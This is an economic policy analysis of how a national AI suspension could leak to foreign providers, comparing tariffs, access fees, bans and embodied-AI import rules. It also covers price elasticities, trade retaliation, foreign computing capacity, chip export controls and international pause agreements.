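A business that buys foreign AI is the nearest equivalent to the German steel importer for liability purposes. It has an address and keeps accounts, so the government can require it to declare these purchases and fine it for omissions. Large foreign providers might also pay directly, as they do under the British digital services tax. Individuals and small providers would be much harder to pursue.

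Existing tax proposals would need changes to work against leakage. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour collecting token taxes through value-added tax systems and exempting business use, because taxing what companies use in production distorts their choices. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt business-to-business services and smaller AI companies. Those exemptions make sense for raising revenue, but a measure against leakage would fail if it exempted businesses that had replaced suspended systems with foreign ones.

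### Why no tariff matches a suspension

CBAM can charge steel importers the same carbon price that European steelmakers pay because that price is a finite number. An AI suspension bars domestic providers from selling the suspended systems at any price, so there is no domestic charge for a border fee to match.

Any finite tariff would therefore give foreign companies the home market to themselves, because they could pay to sell what domestic companies can't sell at all. Putting both groups in the same position would require a ban on foreign sales too.

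A government could make price-matching possible by choosing a milder restriction. It could tax domestic and foreign AI at the same rate, or it could cap the number of tokens people may buy and require every provider, foreign or domestic, to surrender a permit for each million tokens sold. The permits would have a market price, like EU allowances. But either policy would limit AI use without suspending it.

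### How high a tariff would have to be

A government might still prefer a tariff to a ban if it only wanted to make leakage small. Suppose demand is inversely proportional to price:

Q = k / p

If customers spend the same total on tokens whatever the price, the price has to rise tenfold to cut use by 90%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in June 2026, so its price would have to rise to $34.80. That would take a duty of $31.32, a tariff of 900%. The government would receive nine-tenths of what customers spent.

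Even then, V4 Pro would be 30% cheaper than Fable 5, which costs $50. Matching the two prices would take a tariff of about 1,340%. People who were willing to pay for Fable 5 might still buy V4 Pro after the duty if it were good enough for the job. It might not be, since Gordon reports that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best models.

The price gap extends beyond those two products. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses illustrative prices of $30 for a leading model and $1.20 for a small one, both within the commercial range of September 2026. A 900% tariff would raise the small model's price to $12, still less than half the leading model's price.

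The required tariff changes greatly with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity ε is constant, then:

new price / old price = (1 / share of use that remains)^(1/ε)

Here the remaining share is 0.1. The table applies several elasticities to the $3.48 model.

| Elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Price for a 90% cut | Tariff |
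|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Demirer and colleagues, comparing different models | $229 | 6,480% |
| 0.78 | Lisk, main estimate | $67 | 1,810% |
| 1.00 | The example above | $34.80 | 900% |
| 1.11 | Demirer and colleagues, same model from different hosts | $27.70 | 700% |
| 2.00 | Assumed, for comparison | $11.00 | 220% |

None of the estimates fits a national tariff well. The 0.55 estimate does not account for differences in quality between models, so it probably understates how sensitive customers are to price. Lisk's main estimate of 0.78 depends on an assumption about the size of the whole market, and rises to 1.10 under another plausible assumption.

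The figure of 1.11 is for customers who can get the same open-weight model from another host. Switching hosts wouldn't let them avoid a tariff on all foreign AI. Demirer and colleagues expect demand for AI as a whole to be much less sensitive to price, so the tariff would have to be well above 700%. Over several years, however, companies could redesign their products to use less AI, so a lower tariff might eventually be enough.

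*State of AI* gives a much lower figure, with only 0.5–0.7% more use for a 10% lower price. If that were a true elasticity, cutting use by 90% would require a price of more than $100 trillion per million tokens. But the figure is a correlation across models, and expensive models are often popular because they are good, so it can't show how customers would respond to a tariff. None of this research covers a tenfold price increase.

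High tariffs also make evasion more profitable. Suppose a company can run V4 Pro on its own chips for $5 per million tokens. Once the tariff passes 44%, the company saves money by downloading the model, and raising the tariff further, even to 900%, doesn't change its costs. If its demand follows the formula in the first example, its use falls by only 30%.

### Whether trading partners would undo it

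Canada dropped its digital services tax within days of American pressure, while Britain and France have kept theirs. Size and dependence on exports seem to explain much of the difference. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that the 2026 tariff threat covered even EU countries that were only planning such taxes. Irwin and colleagues propose that countries introduce a token tax together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy law and its AI Act despite American opposition.

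A tariff or ban on foreign AI would usually hit American companies, because the United States has most of the leading providers. Smaller countries that imposed one would thus face the pressure that worked on Canada. If the United States itself suspended AI, the main foreign suppliers would be Chinese. Antigua's experience suggests that a large country can ignore a small partner's objections, but China is a large partner, so its objections would probably be harder to ignore.

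Trade rules make a tariff easier to defend than a ban in one respect. The WTO moratorium on digital duties has lapsed, so a country that has not separately promised to forgo such duties can charge them if it finds a way to collect them. A ban fits a domestic suspension better, but it may break commitments on services and so is more likely to need a legal exception. A matching suspension at home would help to justify the ban.

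Supplier countries could also help by restricting their AI exports. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that China has export controls too and could restrict future Chinese models. The American order of June 2026 extended export controls to foreigners' remote use of American software, which had not generally counted as an export. If supplier countries used such controls to support each other's suspensions, the importing country would have fewer foreign services to look for, but the suppliers would have to turn away paying customers.

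### Four measures against four kinds of leakage

The table judges each measure on its own, with the suspension already in force at home.

| Measure | Hosted foreign services | Downloaded open-weight models | AI inside imported products | Development for third countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff | Cuts use if very high | Little effect, and may encourage downloads | No effect unless it also covers goods | Reduces only the developer's home-market revenue |
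| Access fee | Excludes small sellers more than large ones | Almost no effect | No effect | Reduces only the developer's home-market revenue |
| Ban | Strong against large, open providers | Stops open sales of access, but not private copies | Works if inspectors can find the AI | Removes only the developer's home-market revenue |
| Embodied-AI rule | Needs a separate rule for services | Depends on enforcement in the exporting country | Works for some built-in AI, poorly for design work | May persuade countries to join, but cannot stop the development |

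A **tariff** is the weakest match for a suspension. It can discourage casual use and raise revenue, but the customers who most value a suspended capability are the most likely to pay it. If the government fears that a few customers will use AI to attack computer networks, a tariff that removes 90% of ordinary use may barely reduce the danger.

An **access fee** is a fixed yearly payment for permission to serve the home market. Unlike a tariff, it doesn't rise with each token sold. If the fee is $100 million, a company that expects $150 million in profit from the market will pay it and has no reason to sell less, while one that expects $50 million will leave. A fee that rises with revenue would behave much more like a tariff. A fixed fee might concentrate sales among a few large companies that officials can supervise, which is useful if those companies must also submit to safety tests. Under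 a suspension, however, charging the fee amounts to selling foreign companies an exemption.

**Ban.** PartyGaming's departure suggests that large companies with public accounts would mostly obey a ban. Some smaller services would probably keep selling over the internet to customers who already knew how to reach them. Payment controls would affect AI providers less than they affected poker sites, because AI providers don't have to send winnings back. A ban would still take foreign models out of ordinary business software and remove the advertising, support contracts and guarantees that make them easy to use. It is the most effective of the four measures against hosted services, even if it would leave their use well above zero.

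An inspector enforcing the import ban on embodied AI that Trager and colleagues propose might find a banned model in a robot or notice that a toy sends questions to a foreign server. But a battery casing designed with a banned model would show no trace of it, so for such goods the rule depends on the exporting country's own enforcement. A narrow rule for products that run AI looks workable, but one that tried to cover every design and translation made with AI would block large amounts of ordinary trade, because inspectors would have to guess where AI had been used.

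None of the four measures can stop a foreign laboratory from developing AI for third countries. Suppose a laboratory in one foreign country trains a model and sells it in another. The home country has no shipment to inspect, no customer to fine and no payment to block. It can deny the laboratory revenue from its own market, which may slow the work, but the laboratory can continue with money from other customers, investors or its government. To do more, the home country has to control something the laboratory needs or reach an agreement with the government that regulates the laboratory.

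### Foreign computing capacity

Foreign providers can take over only as much work as their computers can handle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in November 2026 that the Horinger site had 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

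Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power, 72 of them in the United States. The American government suspends everything running on those 72, and other countries free up 7 of their 28 units for American customers. If foreign models use as much computation per token as American ones, those 7 units can immediately replace at most 7/72, or about 10%, of the suspended use. If foreign models use a tenth as much, the 7 units can replace nearly all of it.

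Demirer and colleagues found open models to be about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar measured intelligence. Some of that gap reflects profit margins, so it doesn't prove that open models need 90% less computation. But the gap is a good reason not to treat a shortage of foreign chips as a firm limit on leakage in tokens. The shortage probably limits development leakage more, because training a new leading model is more demanding than running an existing one.

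The effect of a national suspension also depends on where the computers are. If Britain suspended AI, American data centres could serve British customers with a small part of their capacity. If the United States did, a shortage of computing power abroad would limit the shift to foreign services far more than it would for a country with few data centres of its own. The United States could also extend its order to American companies' foreign sites. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power.

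A suspension could itself increase foreign AI capacity. Owners of idle American chips would lose money and want to sell them, and chips are much easier to ship abroad than a blast furnace.

### Chip controls and wider membership

Export controls on chips can slow the development of AI meant for third countries because they restrict an input, regardless of who the customers are. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. It estimates that smuggling in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's domestic supply in 2028 would still leave Huawei at about 11% of Nvidia's output.

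Looser export controls would change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Smuggling already weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made the estimate. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to stop such rentals.

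Controls create a delay, and its length depends on how fast foreign capacity grows. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 H100 equivalents in August 2026 to 141,000 by early 2028. At that growth rate, the site would match Colossus 2's current capacity in about seven years. If its capacity doubled every year instead, this would take less than four years. Developers may also combine several sites or find ways to train with less computation, which would shorten both estimates.

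*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for a joint pause by the United States and China. In a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the two countries would pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts and resume in 2040. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement late could pass the frozen limit faster than one that broke it early. The same reasoning applies to a suspension by one country, except that its rivals would not have to hide their AI development.

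According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a domestic American halt would be easier to start than an international one but unlikely to last. The paper argues that even a short pause will have to include China if the American lead is small. In the carbon models, China's participation reduced leakage through lost competitiveness more than a border charge did. AI computing is so concentrated that an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 80% of the capacity added since 2022. An equally broad agreement on carbon would need many more governments.

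Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. *The Closing Window* argues that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification, and that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow AI as to halt it. A country that had already built a system to enforce a suspension at home could therefore offer part of what the agreement needs. Faivre and Cen similarly argue for coordinating taxes, because a tax on data centres in one place gives companies a reason to train and run models elsewhere.

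### Whether harms are interchangeable across borders

Economists can subtract increases in emissions abroad from cuts at home because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The harm from a million AI tokens varies, because they might translate a menu or help someone break into a hospital's computers, and because the provider's safeguards affect which requests succeed.

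If average harm per token were known, the leakage rate could include it:

L(harm) = L(use) × (harm per token abroad / harm per token at home)

Suppose 30% of suspended use moves to foreign models. If those models cause four times as much harm per token as domestic ones because they have weaker safeguards, L(harm) is 120% and the suspension increases total harm. If they cause half as much because they are less capable, L(harm) is 15%. Nobody has reliable figures for this ratio, and an average would hide rare disasters that matter more than millions of ordinary requests.

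Where the harm occurs also matters. Bad medical advice from a chatbot harms the patient who follows it. Job losses from automation may fall mainly where companies adopt AI, although competition can spread them elsewhere. A government that suspends AI to prevent such harms could achieve much of its aim by keeping foreign systems out of the home market, even if other countries keep using them.

Other harms cross borders easily, as Trager and colleagues emphasise. An AI system that attacks computer networks or helps make a biological weapon can hurt people in a country that has banned it. For these harms, a training run for customers in a third country undermines the suspension even if no customer at home uses the model.

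Measuring leakage by computing power can also mislead. If a laboratory moves abroad with only a tenth of its computing power, the development leakage rate is 10%, but the laboratory may still build the same dangerous system a few years later. The suspension would then have delayed the danger rather than removed 90% of it. The delay could be valuable if people used it to make such systems safer or to bring more countries into an agreement.
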